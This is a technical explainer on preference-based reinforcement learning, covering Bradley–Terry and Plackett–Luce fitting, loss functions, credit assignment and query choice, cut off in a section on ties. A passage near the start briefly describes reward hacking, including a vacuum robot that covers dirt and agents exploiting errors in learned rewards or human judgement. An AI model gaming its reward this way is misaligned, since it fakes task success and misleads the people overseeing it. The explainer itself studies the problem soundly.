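# Preference-based reinforcement learning: learning utility functions from comparisons and rankings

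## What preference-based reinforcement learning is

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL) is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, from judgements that one behaviour is better than another. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act by trial and error. Usually a designer writes a formula that scores the agent after each action, and the agent learns to get high scores. In PBRL, a person instead looks at pairs of behaviours and picks the better one in each pair, and an algorithm works out from these choices how the agent should act. Most current methods fit a utility function, which gives higher scores to preferred behaviour, and then train the agent to score well.

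### The setting, with and without a reward

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state *s* and takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. For a simulated hopping robot, the state might include the angles and speeds of its joints, and the action might be the forces its motors apply. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory.

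The reward function *R(s, a)* turns this into a learning problem by attaching a number to every step. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards:

R(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here τ is the trajectory and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the expectation averages over randomness in the environment and often in the policy.

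In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) define preference-based reinforcement learning by replacing only the reward in the standard reinforcement learning problem. For each pair of trajectories, they use the probability that the annotator (the person who compares them) prefers the first to the second, because people make mistakes. The agent never observes this probability directly, only a finite list of the annotator's answers.

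Annotators can compare actions, states or whole trajectories. Actions are hard to judge because the annotator has to foresee their long-term consequences. A trajectory includes the outcome, so most methods ask about trajectories or segments of them. This makes learning harder, because the algorithm gets only one answer for a whole sequence of steps and has to infer which steps accounted for it.

As Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) point out in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, a numerical reward ranks all trajectories from worst to best. Comparisons may leave some pairs unranked. For example, a doctor may decline to rank two courses of treatment if each does better on a different medical goal. A method that fits a single utility function assumes that the annotator's preferences form a complete ranking.

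### Why designers avoid writing the reward

A small change in the reward can produce very different behaviour, and Wirth and colleagues identify four problems that make rewards hard to design. One is reward hacking, in which the agent collects the reward without doing the task. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, so it covers the dirt up. Another is reward shaping, in which designers add bonuses for progress because a reward given only at the goal provides little feedback. They then have to balance the bonuses against the goal.

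Some applications call for an infinite penalty because an event must never happen. Standard algorithms can't handle infinite values, so the designer picks a finite one. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a cancer treatment study that assigned a reward of −60 to the patient's death. Finally, the designer may know that speed and safety both matter without knowing how much of one to give up for the other, and ends up trying out weights until the behaviour looks right.

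Comparisons help with some of these more than others. Trade-offs are the easiest case, because annotators weigh the objectives as they choose and never have to state the weights. There is also good evidence that comparisons help with shaping. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained an agent on the driving game Enduro, where random exploration rarely gets a car past its rivals. Annotators tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting agent beat one trained on the game's real score with the same kind of algorithm.

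Learning from comparisons only partly solves the problem of infinite penalties. An annotator can choose survival every time without assigning death a number, but a fitted utility function will still give death a finite score. Reward hacking also remains a problem, because the fitted function is itself a reward with errors an agent can exploit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the effectiveness of human feedback against such problems as debated, and notes that agents may learn to exploit mistakes in human judgement.

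### Showing and judging

A designer who cannot write the reward might show the agent what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's demonstrations, assumes that the expert is maximising some hidden reward, and searches for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. PBRL instead learns from an evaluator's preferences between the agent's own attempts.

The difference matters most when nobody can demonstrate the task. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) considered robot swarms. A person can hardly play the part of one robot in a swarm, and usually does not know what each robot should do, but can see whether one attempt went better than another. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) listed further differences: inverse reinforcement learning solved a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round, and it relied on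 informative, ready-made descriptions of the state. Those contrasts are now dated. Later PBRL methods also run full reinforcement learning, but the two fields still differ in whether the person supplies demonstrations or preferences.

Learning from demonstrations and learning from comparisons are mathematically close. Wirth and colleagues note that one can treat a demonstration as a set of implied comparisons in which the expert's trajectory is preferred to every other, and many of the same fitting techniques then apply. But a fixed set of demonstrations provides no feedback on anything new the agent tries, so they think methods that rely on one cannot improve on the demonstrator. Kaufmann and colleagues say only that these methods have difficulty doing so, and add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. However, each demonstration carries far more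 information than a two-way choice, which yields at most one bit. The two approaches combine well, since demonstrations can provide the agent's initial training and comparisons can then refine its behaviour.

### What to learn from the answers

Given a set of comparisons, an algorithm can learn a policy directly, learn a model that predicts preferences, or learn a utility function.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli learned a policy directly from preferences. They assumed that the annotator has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever of two short trajectories is closer to what that policy would have done from the same starting state. Each answer updates a probability distribution over possible policies. The weakness of this approach is that it needs a measure of distance between trajectories. Wilson and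 colleagues used the geometric distance between states and actions, which Wirth and colleagues doubt works in many problems with large state spaces. The annotator in the experiments was a program that knew the target policy, so the results don't show how well the method works with people.

Fürnkranz and colleagues instead trained a preference model, which takes a state and two actions and predicts which action is preferable. In each state, every pairwise prediction counts as a vote, and the policy takes the action with the most votes. They argue that an agent doesn't need exact utilities to act well, but that if it learns only the best action, it lacks the information about the runners-up that it needs to explore. This is a sensible compromise when the agent has a short list of actions, which a robot that can apply any force within a range does not have.

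A utility function assigns a number to a whole trajectory, normally by adding up a per-step utility for each state and action:

U(τ) = U(s₀, a₀) + U(s₁, a₁) + U(s₂, a₂) + …

Many papers call the per-step utility the reward. Wirth and colleagues avoid that word for two reasons. The estimated utility changes as the annotator gives more answers, whereas a reward function is fixed. The estimate also doesn't have to match the annotator's actual criterion, as long as it leads to the same best policy.

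A utility function can score behaviour that nobody has judged. This matters because deep reinforcement learning may need thousands of hours of experience, and no one can watch all of it. Christiano and colleagues collected answers on less than 1% of their agents' interactions with the environment and used the fitted function to score the rest. They estimate that this reduced the human feedback needed by roughly three orders of magnitude. Learning the utility function as a separate step also lets engineers use ordinary supervised learning and test the function separately from the agent, but any error in the function carries over into the agent's training. Kaufmann and colleagues report that this approach came to dominate the field after 2017, though direct policy learning has recently come back for language models.

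### The loop

Christiano and colleagues used an iterative procedure to train a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which it is unclear how to write a reward. The training took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time.

The policy starts out random. The program cuts segments from the policy's behaviour and shows the annotator two of them as video clips, each one or two seconds long. The annotator picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare them, in which case the program discards the pair. The program then trains a neural network, which computes a utility for each step, to predict all the answers so far. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the policy, using these utilities as rewards. The new policy behaves differently, which provides new segments to compare. In practice these processes run in parallel, so the agent does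 not have to wait for the annotator.

Repeating this cycle many times is essential. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. Early comparisons cover only an untrained agent's behaviour. As the agent improves, it reaches situations where the utility function is only a guess, and it optimises that guess. New comparisons of the agent's current behaviour correct the utility function in those situations.

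On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with about 700 comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Answers from people were 50% to 100% as efficient as answers computed from that reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons per game. The agent did well at Enduro but never cleared the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. Paid contractors had only a sentence or two describing each task and averaged three to five seconds per answer.

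### From utilities to choices: the Bradley–Terry model

To fit a utility function to answers, an algorithm needs a response model: an assumed link between the utilities of two items and the probability that the annotator picks one over the other. Nearly everyone uses the model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two segments A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(U(A)) / (exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(U(A) − U(B)))).

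Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A equal A's total utility minus B's. Suppose A's three steps have utilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, and B's three steps have utilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The sums, which the literature calls partial returns, are 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1, so the model gives a 73% chance that the annotator chooses A. The chance is 50% when the difference is 0, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3.

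The Elo rating system in chess uses the same curve to convert the gap between two players' ratings into a predicted win rate for the stronger player. One unit of utility corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

The formula depends only on differences in utility, so adding 10 to the utility of every segment changes no prediction. Because the answers therefore cannot determine a zero point, Christiano and colleagues adjust their per-step utilities to average zero. Fitting means searching for the utility function that makes the recorded answers most probable. The formula has many critics, and people may not actually choose this way.

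### Two meanings of "utility"

In economics and decision theory, "utility" has an older and stricter meaning. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived utilities from choices between lotteries, which are gambles with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. If a person's choices among such gambles meet certain consistency conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the gamble the person prefers. The choices also determine the relative spacing of the utilities. For example, if the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, a middling outcome has utility 0.6 for someone who is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome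 and a 40% chance of the worst.

PBRL annotators normally compare two clips of things that have already happened, not gambles. The spacing between utilities comes from how reliably they choose, and one unit is the gap that produces a 73% majority. This spacing measures consistency of choice, not willingness to take risks. *Expected utility* (2002), a text on the economist John Quiggin's website, cites the statistician Leonard Savage's warning, made as early as 1954, against confusing von Neumann–Morgenstern utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". Wirth and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their usage may depart from utility theory.

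However, the agent maximises the expected value of these numbers, as though they had come from choices between lotteries. Suppose the fitted scores are 0 for a fall, 1 for a slow walk and 2 for a run. A certain slow walk then has the same value as a coin toss between falling and running, although no annotator said so. This does little harm when chance plays little part, because the agent just has to find the top-scoring trajectory, which depends only on the order of the scores. But the spacing between scores matters a great deal in medical treatment, where the same plan can cure one patient and kill another.

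### History

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the field to two groups that independently introduced the idea at the same European machine learning conference in 2011. Akrour and colleagues had a robot demonstrate a policy, asked a person to rank it against earlier ones, fitted a score to the rankings and used the score to find the next policy to demonstrate. They tested this on a robot in a maze and on a pair of robots that had to coordinate. Weiwei Cheng and colleagues, in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), learned to rank the actions available in each state, and Fürnkranz and colleagues built their formal framework on that paper the following year. Also in 2012, Akrour and colleagues added a method for choosing which policy to demonstrate next. They found that a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small test problems, driving an underpowered car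 up a hill and planning a simulated cancer treatment. The utility functions of this period were mostly weighted sums of features.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with deep neural networks, which let the method handle simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and video games without hand-made features. They also asked people to compare short clips, whereas Akrour and colleagues had shown whole trajectories. This took about a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time. Researchers then applied the method to language models, where an annotator typically compares two replies to the same prompt and the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Kaufmann and colleagues, RLHF at first meant the same thing as PBRL but now also covers ratings, corrections and written comments. The older name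 is still used, for instance in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026). *PB²* (2025) and *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (2025) both present the 2017 approach, pairwise comparisons with a Bradley–Terry model, as the standard form of the method.

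## Fitting a utility function to comparisons and rankings

Early PBRL used weighted sums of features as utility functions, and these are still the easiest case to follow. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a warehouse by several routes, and a supervisor compares recordings of them two at a time. An engineer describes each route by the minutes it takes and the number of near-misses with people on foot. Route A takes 10 minutes and has 2 near-misses, route B takes 13 minutes and has 1, and route C takes 14 minutes and has 1. The supervisor prefers A to B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 73 of 100.

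### Scoring the routes

The engineer wants to know how much a minute costs by the supervisor's standards, and how much a near-miss costs. Call these unknown costs *c* and *k*. The utility of a route is then

U(route) = −c × minutes − k × near-misses.

Route A is three minutes faster than B but has one more near-miss, so U(A) − U(B) = 3c − k, where c is the utility lost per minute and k is the utility lost per near-miss. Route B is one minute faster than C and otherwise the same, so U(B) − U(C) = c. The Bradley–Terry model converts each difference into a choice probability. A difference of 1 gives 73%, which is the rate in both sets of answers, so c = 1 and 3c − k = 1. Therefore k = 2, and a near-miss lowers utility as much as two extra minutes.

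These penalties also predict the results of comparisons that the supervisor never made. The utilities of A, B and C are −14, −15 and −16, so A leads C by 2 and the supervisor should prefer it 88% of the time. A new route D, which takes 11 minutes and has no near-misses, scores −11 and ranks first. D is quicker and safer than B and C, so any positive penalties would rank it above them. Its rank above A depends on the fitted trade-off, because D takes a minute longer but avoids two near-misses.

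Suppose the supervisor is less consistent and picks the favourite in only 62 of 100 answers for each pair. That rate corresponds to a utility difference of about 0.5, so each extra minute lowers utility by 0.5 and each near-miss lowers it by 1. Both weights have halved, but a near-miss is still as bad as two extra minutes, and the order of the routes is the same. The predicted chance that A beats C falls to 73%. The size of the weights reflects how consistently the supervisor chooses, and their ratio gives the trade-off between time and near-misses.

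### The likelihood and its gradient

With two weights and two observed rates, an exact solution exists. Real data usually contain many more pairs than weights, and no set of weights matches every rate. The algorithm then looks for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable.

For each answer *i*, take the features of the chosen item, subtract those of the rejected item, and call the result xᵢ. With weights *w*, the chosen item's lead in utility is w·xᵢ, which means multiplying each feature difference by its weight and adding up. Writing σ(z) for the Bradley–Terry curve 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the log-likelihood of all the answers is

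log L(w) = Σᵢ log σ(w·xᵢ),

and its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, is

∇ log L(w) = Σᵢ (1 − σ(w·xᵢ)) xᵢ.

The factor 1 − σ(w·xᵢ) is the probability of the opposite answer under the current weights, so surprising answers move the weights further. If the feature differences are the same, an answer with a predicted probability of 5% moves the weights 19 times as far as one with a probability of 95%.

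In the routes example, gradient ascent first moves the near-miss weight in the wrong direction. With both weights at zero, every prediction is 50%, and the gradient is −92 for minutes and +23 for near-misses. The first step therefore makes near-misses count in a route's favour, because the supervisor's favourite, A, has more of them than B. With a step size of 0.01, the weights become −0.92 and +0.23, and the model predicts that A beats B 95% of the time. The supervisor chose A only 73% of the time, so later steps lower the near-miss weight until it settles at −2. When the utility function is a weighted sum, the log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum, so small uphill steps are enough to find the best fit.

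If the supervisor's choices are perfectly consistent, for example always A over B and B over C, larger weights always fit better, so the search for the best weights never converges. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) prevents this by capping the overall size of the weights. Penalizing large weights has much the same effect.

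### Logistic, probit and hinge losses

Engineers usually describe the same procedure as minimising a loss, a number that says how badly the utility function fits each answer. Taking the negative of the log-likelihood gives the logistic loss. Two other losses are common in the PBRL literature, and all three depend only on *d*, the utility of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one:

- logistic: log(1 + exp(−d))
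- probit: −log Φ(d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and *s* sets its spread
- hinge: max(0, 1 − d)

The table compares them, with *s* set so that the probit curve also gives 73% at a lead of 1.

| Lead of the chosen item | Logistic | Probit | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2 |
| −3 | 3.05 | 3.43 | 4 |
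| −6 | 6.00 | 9.12 | 7 |

The probit loss comes from a 1927 model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which each item's appeal varies from moment to moment along a normal curve. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, chose this model over Bradley–Terry because it better matches the statistical assumptions of their method and includes an estimate of uncertainty, which helps pick the next question. They convert each preference probability directly into a utility difference with the inverse of the cumulative normal curve, then fit the differences by least squares. In the route example, 73% becomes a difference of 0.61, so a minute lowers utility by 0.61 and a near-miss lowers it by 1.23. A near-miss still counts twice as much as a minute, and the predicted probability of preferring A over C is 89% instead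 of 88%.

In practice, the choice between logistic and probit matters mainly when an answer strongly contradicts the fitted utilities. If an annotator picks an item whose utility is 6 lower than the alternative's, perhaps by pressing the wrong key, the probit loss is 1.5 times the logistic loss, so the mistake distorts the probit fit more.

The hinge loss differs from both in ignoring the size of a majority. Take the 73 answers for A and the 27 for B. Widening A's lead up to 1 reduces the loss on the 73 faster than it increases the loss on the 27. Beyond 1 there is nothing left to gain on the 73, so the best lead is exactly 1. A majority of 62 or 95 gives the same result. (This leaves aside the penalty on large weights that hinge methods normally add.)

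This can distort the trade-off. If the supervisor had preferred B to C in 95 answers instead of 73, the logistic fit would make a near-miss worth about 2.7 minutes, while the hinge fit would leave it at 2. Wirth and colleagues list several early PBRL methods that used the hinge loss, which standard ranking software can minimise. The hinge loss is reasonable when only the order matters, but it provides no choice probabilities. Wirth and colleagues also mention a cruder option, counting the answers that the utility function contradicts. That count is hard to minimise, and it treats small errors the same as large ones.

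### When one set of weights is not enough

A single best estimate does not show how far to trust it. Bayesian fitting keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights. It starts from a prior, which expresses what seemed plausible before any answers came in, and multiplies it by the likelihood:

P(w | answers) ∝ P(w) × Πᵢ σ(w·xᵢ).

To predict how good a new trajectory is, the program averages its utility over this distribution.

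With a nearly flat prior and 100 answers per pair, the route data give an estimated penalty of 1.0 ± 0.2 per minute and 2.0 ± 0.7 per near-miss. D's lead over A is 3.0 ± 1.2, so D is almost certainly better. If the supervisor had given only 11 answers per pair and picked the favourite in 8 of them, which is also 73%, the best estimate would hardly change. But D's lead would be 2.9 ± 3.6, with about a one in five chance that A is the better route.

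Keeping the distribution is therefore most useful when answers are few, or when the agent will be choosing among behaviours unlike those the annotator compared. It also helps a program choose its next question. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which an agent that relies on a single estimate, the best-fitting utilities, provably falls short of the best action by at least 0.1 on average, however many answers it collects. Some actions appear in too few comparisons, so the agent can overestimate one by chance and choose it. If the agent instead scores each action by a cautious lower estimate, the shortfall shrinks towards zero as answers accumulate.

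The drawback is that the logistic likelihood gives no simple formula for the distribution over the weights. Programs approximate it by drawing many random samples of the weights, which Wirth and colleagues describe as computationally intensive. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019) avoids this in one version of its method by replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line, so that fitting becomes ordinary Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact solution. However, a straight line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1, so it makes sense only when utility differences are small. When a simple model is fitted to thousands of answers, the distribution becomes so narrow that the single best estimate works just as well.

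### Rankings

An annotator who has watched three routes might as well put all three in order. The Plackett–Luce model, named after the statistician Robin Plackett and the psychologist Duncan Luce, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best item, then the best of those remaining, and so on. For three items,

P(A, then B, then C) = exp(U(A)) / (exp(U(A)) + exp(U(B)) + exp(U(C))) × exp(U(B)) / (exp(U(B)) + exp(U(C))).

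With the fitted utilities, A has a 67% chance of coming first, and B then has a 73% chance of beating C, so the full ranking has a probability of 49%. With two items, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The gradient works much as before, but each choice now moves the weights towards the chosen item's features and away from the average features of all the items still available.

A common shortcut is to split the ranking into pairs. A ranking of A, B and C becomes three answers, A over B, B over C and A over C, and the program fits them as if the annotator had given them separately. OpenAI used this method to train InstructGPT, a language model, on people's rankings of replies. For the routes, the product of the three pairwise probabilities is 47%, but the same products for all six possible rankings add up to only 87%. The other 13% is the probability of circular answers, such as A over B,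 B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. Splitting therefore treats A over C as new evidence, although it already follows from the other two answers.

Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting rankings into pairs and fitting the full ranking likelihood both converge to the true weights if annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model. With many rankings, estimates from the full likelihood vary less. In simulations with rankings of four and nine items, the full likelihood also had smaller errors, and its advantage was larger with nine. One of their guarantees for limited data is worse for the full likelihood as rankings get longer, but they think this reflects a loose proof. The simulated annotators followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly, so the results don't show which method works better on rankings from people. Splitting is convenient because it works with any program written for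 pairs.

A ranking of nine items provides 36 pairwise comparisons, but people struggle to hold nine options in mind, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask for no more than seven. Another approach fits the utility function to the rank numbers by regression, without using choice probabilities. Wirth and colleagues call the resulting scale somewhat arbitrary because it makes every step in the ranking the same size. Among the routes, D leads A by 3 and A leads B by 1, but rank numbers would make these two gaps equal.

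### What the utility function scores

Minutes and near-misses add up along a route, so the fitted weights also score each step, with −1 for every minute and −2 for every near-miss. Other criteria are harder to divide into steps. Wirth and colleagues classify utility functions by whether they score a whole trajectory, a single step or the long-run prospects of a state.

A utility function for whole trajectories can use any feature of the complete behaviour, such as how smooth the motion was or whether the robot reached its destination, and fitting it doesn't require working out which steps deserve credit. But someone usually has to choose a short list of features suited to the task. The agent also gets only one score at the end of each attempt, so it has to search for policies by testing them on complete attempts, without the step-by-step feedback that standard reinforcement learning algorithms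 use.

Per-step utilities provide that feedback, but they require the annotator's standard to be a sum over steps, with each term depending only on the current state and action. Suppose the supervisor cares only whether a route has any near-misses, not how many. The first near-miss should then carry a large penalty and later ones none, so no fixed penalty per near-miss is right. The engineer can fix this by adding to the state a record of whether a near-miss has already happened. The same problem arises when the annotator can see something that the state leaves out. Where the requirement holds, per-step utilities generalize well to a warehouse with a different layout, because the penalty per minute stays the same.

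The long-run value of a state measures how good everything that follows will be if the agent acts well from there. An agent that knows these values and where its actions lead can choose the action that leads to the best next state. But long-run values are hard for annotators to judge, because to compare two junctions in the warehouse, the supervisor has to imagine the best way to continue from each. Zhu and colleagues analyse a version that scores state–action pairs by their long-run value, so the agent can take the highest-scoring action without predicting where it leads. The fitting procedure is the same as for other pairwise comparisons. However, long-run values hold only for one environment and one best policy. If someone blocks an aisle on route D, the values along it become wrong, while the penalties for minutes and near-misses remain correct.

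### Dividing a judgement among the steps

Most current methods collect judgements of whole segments but need utilities for individual steps, so they have to divide each judgement among the steps. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, segment A's three steps had utilities of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7, a total of 2, and the model gave A a 73% chance of being preferred to segment B. If the annotator picks A, the gradient of the log-likelihood is 0.27 for the utility of each step in A and −0.27 for each step in B. A single answer therefore doesn't distinguish between steps in the same segment, and utilities of 2, 0 and 0 for A would fit it equally well.

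Differences between steps emerge only when the same states and actions turn up in many segments, some preferred and some not. Novoseller and colleagues show this in its simplest form. They describe a trajectory by how many times it visits each state–action pair, and give every pair its own utility. If *x* is the difference in visit counts between two trajectories and *y* is +½ or −½ depending on the answer, their estimate of the utilities is

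r = (λI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that keeps the estimates small when data are scarce. After one answer, each pair's utility is proportional to the difference in visits. Say the preferred trajectory passed through a loading bay three more times than the other and through a blind corner one fewer time. With λ = 1, the loading bay gets 0.14 and the blind corner −0.05. Places that both trajectories visited equally often get nothing. Perhaps the corner was the real reason for the answer, but only further comparisons, with other mixtures of places, can reveal that.

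This method did well with simulated annotators on three small problems, the largest of which had about 300 state–action pairs. A robot with a camera has far too many possible states for each to have its own utility.

Bewley and Lecue first estimate a score for each whole trajectory and divide it equally among the trajectory's steps. The utility of a region, meaning a group of similar states and actions, is then the average share of the steps that fall in it. They consider equal division the weakest assumption available when nobody knows which steps mattered. However, it can give a region credit or blame for outcomes it didn't affect. For example, a corridor that successful runs happen to use gets credit for their success.

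Neural networks don't automatically learn how utility varies within a segment. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, fitted a standard per-step network to comparisons of a simulated robot arm closing a box. The network's utilities were almost flat within each segment, although the true reward varied sharply. They argue that the loss stops separating two segments once the preferred one is ahead. That is true of the hinge loss once the lead exceeds 1, but the logistic loss they used keeps separating the segments, though more and more weakly. It seems more likely that the utilities were flat because the loss pushes the utility of every step in a segment equally.

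Their remedy uses one expert demonstration. For each step in a segment, the program finds the most similar step in the demonstration, and the closer the match, the more weight the step gets in the segment's total. With 200 simulated answers, success at closing the box rose from 2% to 41%, and at a sweeping task from 23% to 75%. The standard method had already nearly mastered a lever-pulling task, which left little room for improvement. An agent that simply imitated the demonstration closed the box only 18% of the time. The method also did well with 200 answers from people on two tasks. However, it gives little weight to steps unlike anything the expert did, such as a collision, even though the collision may be why the annotator disliked the segment.

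*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent without dividing the judgement of a segment among its steps. It fits an advantage function, which scores an action against the alternatives in the same state, to comparisons of segments. The agent then learns by imitating recorded actions, with more weight on those that score well. The weight depends on the action's own score in one version and on its segment's total score in the other. On ten simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 comparisons each, agents succeeded 78% of the time with segment totals and 63% to 67% with single-step scores. With 50 comparisons, the figures were about 51% and 40% to 44%.

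These results suggest that the totals were more reliable than the single-step scores. Even so, the agents trained on totals agreed only weakly with the expert's ranking of segments. Their rank correlation was 0.22, compared with 0.05 for single steps, where 1 is perfect agreement. The recordings also favoured totals, because they came from four policies of different skill, and a segment by a poor policy tends to be poor throughout. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that single-step scores would probably work better if segments mixed good and bad actions.

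### Kernels, trees and neural networks

A near-miss may matter more in a crowded aisle than at an empty loading bay. A weighted sum of minutes and near-misses cannot express this unless the engineer thinks to add a feature for near-misses in crowds. More flexible utility functions can learn such combinations from the answers, but they generally need more answers to do so.

Kernel methods score a trajectory or a step by its similarity to examples in the data. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian version that also estimates the uncertainty of each score, which is higher for trajectories or steps unlike any the annotator has judged. In the experiments by Novoseller and colleagues, Gaussian processes often did best, though all the fitting methods they tested worked well. Kernel methods suit small sets of answers, but someone has to define what counts as similar, and the computation grows quickly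 with the amount of data.

Bewley and Lecue represent the utility function as a decision tree. The tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot is within a metre of someone and whether it is moving faster than walking pace, and each combination of answers has a fixed utility. Their algorithm adds the questions that most improve the fit, then prunes the tree, trading accuracy against size. An engineer can check the result for mistakes line by line, which is hardly possible with a neural network. But the utility jumps at each threshold, and a small tree can be too crude for complex behaviour.

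Neural networks are now the usual choice because they can work directly from joint angles or video images. The likelihood is the same as before, and the program calculates how each of the network's weights affects the two totals. However, fitting can now stop at a local maximum that isn't the best fit overall, and a large network can fit a few hundred answers in many different ways.

For weighted sums, Zhu and colleagues show that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of answers. Keeping the same error with ten times as many features takes about ten times as many answers, and halving the error takes four times as many. Their main analysis assumes that the features are fixed in advance, so it doesn't provide an estimate for a network that learns its own. In practice, Akrour and colleagues managed with a few dozen rankings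 for weighted sums, whereas Christiano and colleagues used hundreds or thousands of comparisons for neural networks. The tasks in the second case were also much harder, so the type of function explains only part of the difference.

With very few answers, preferences may not help at all. In tests by Taranovic and colleagues, three of the competing methods did worse with 50 comparisons than plain imitation of the recorded behaviour. More elaborate networks do not solve this problem. Gao and colleagues compared a simple network with a transformer, which reads a segment as a whole, on eight robot-arm tasks with 100 answers each. The simple network averaged 45% success and the transformer 34%. Taranovic and colleagues found no difference between the two types of network in their own method with 500 comparisons.

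*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2022) reviews ways to get more training data from each answer. A program can cut a judged segment into shorter clips and assume that the judgement still holds. It can also label pairs that nobody has judged, wherever the utility function makes a confident prediction. Both methods rely on guesses about what the annotator would have said, and wrong guesses become training data. Errors in the original answers also do harm. In benchmark tests described in the review, two leading neural-network methods did well with error-free simulated annotators but much worse when the annotators made mistakes.

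## Choosing what to compare and which questions to ask

In the warehouse example, the supervisor gave 100 answers about routes B and C, which differ only by one minute. Those answers determined the penalty per minute but gave no information about the penalty for near-misses. An annotator's time is often the scarcest resource in PBRL, so the choice of items and questions matters a good deal.

### Actions, states, segments and trajectories

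Suppose the supervisor has to choose whether the robot turns left or right at a junction. The supervisor might prefer left because that aisle is clear at the moment, or because it leads to the destination sooner. Wirth and colleagues distinguish between these short-term and long-term judgements. A short-term judgement holds only in the state where the annotator made it, so the algorithm can't weigh a poor turn at one junction against a good turn at another. Long-term judgements are easy to use, because the agent takes the preferred action in every state. But they require foresight, so Fürnkranz and colleagues used a known policy to complete the run after each action, which let the annotator compare sample outcomes.

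An annotator can also compare two states, such as standing at the loading bay and standing at a blind corner. Such a comparison can relate distant parts of the warehouse, whereas a comparison of actions concerns a single place. But the same ambiguity remains. If the annotator judges only the immediate situation, the algorithm can't tell whether one visit to an excellent state is worth several visits to a good one.

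Whole trajectories show the outcome, but the algorithm must infer how much each step contributed to the preference. Segments are a compromise, since a two-second clip contains fewer steps that could explain the preference but may end before the consequences appear.

A preference between two trajectories is especially hard to interpret when they start in different places. Suppose one robot starts 20 metres from its destination and arrives in two minutes, while another starts at the far end of the warehouse and takes ten minutes by an excellent route. If the supervisor prefers the first run, it may be because the robot drove better or just because it had an easier start. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different initial states, which is why methods that compare whole trajectories normally start both from the same state.

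Per-step utilities partly solve this problem. Christiano and colleagues compared clips that began in different states, and a per-step utility function can represent an easy start by assigning high utility to the states near the destination. This works if annotators judge how good the situation is, but less well if they make allowances for a difficult start, as someone judging skill would.

The problem hardly arises for language models, because both replies answer the same prompt. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, point out that anything that depends only on the prompt therefore cancels out of the comparison. Restoring an identical starting state can be difficult with physical robots. For this reason, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, don't require a shared start, although their simulator could provide one. They compare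 single camera images drawn at random from all of the robot's attempts.

### Ties

An annotator who sees no difference between two clips can guess, call a tie or skip the pair. A common way to fit a tie is to count it as half an answer for each item. If *d* is the fitted lead of one item over the other, the loss is

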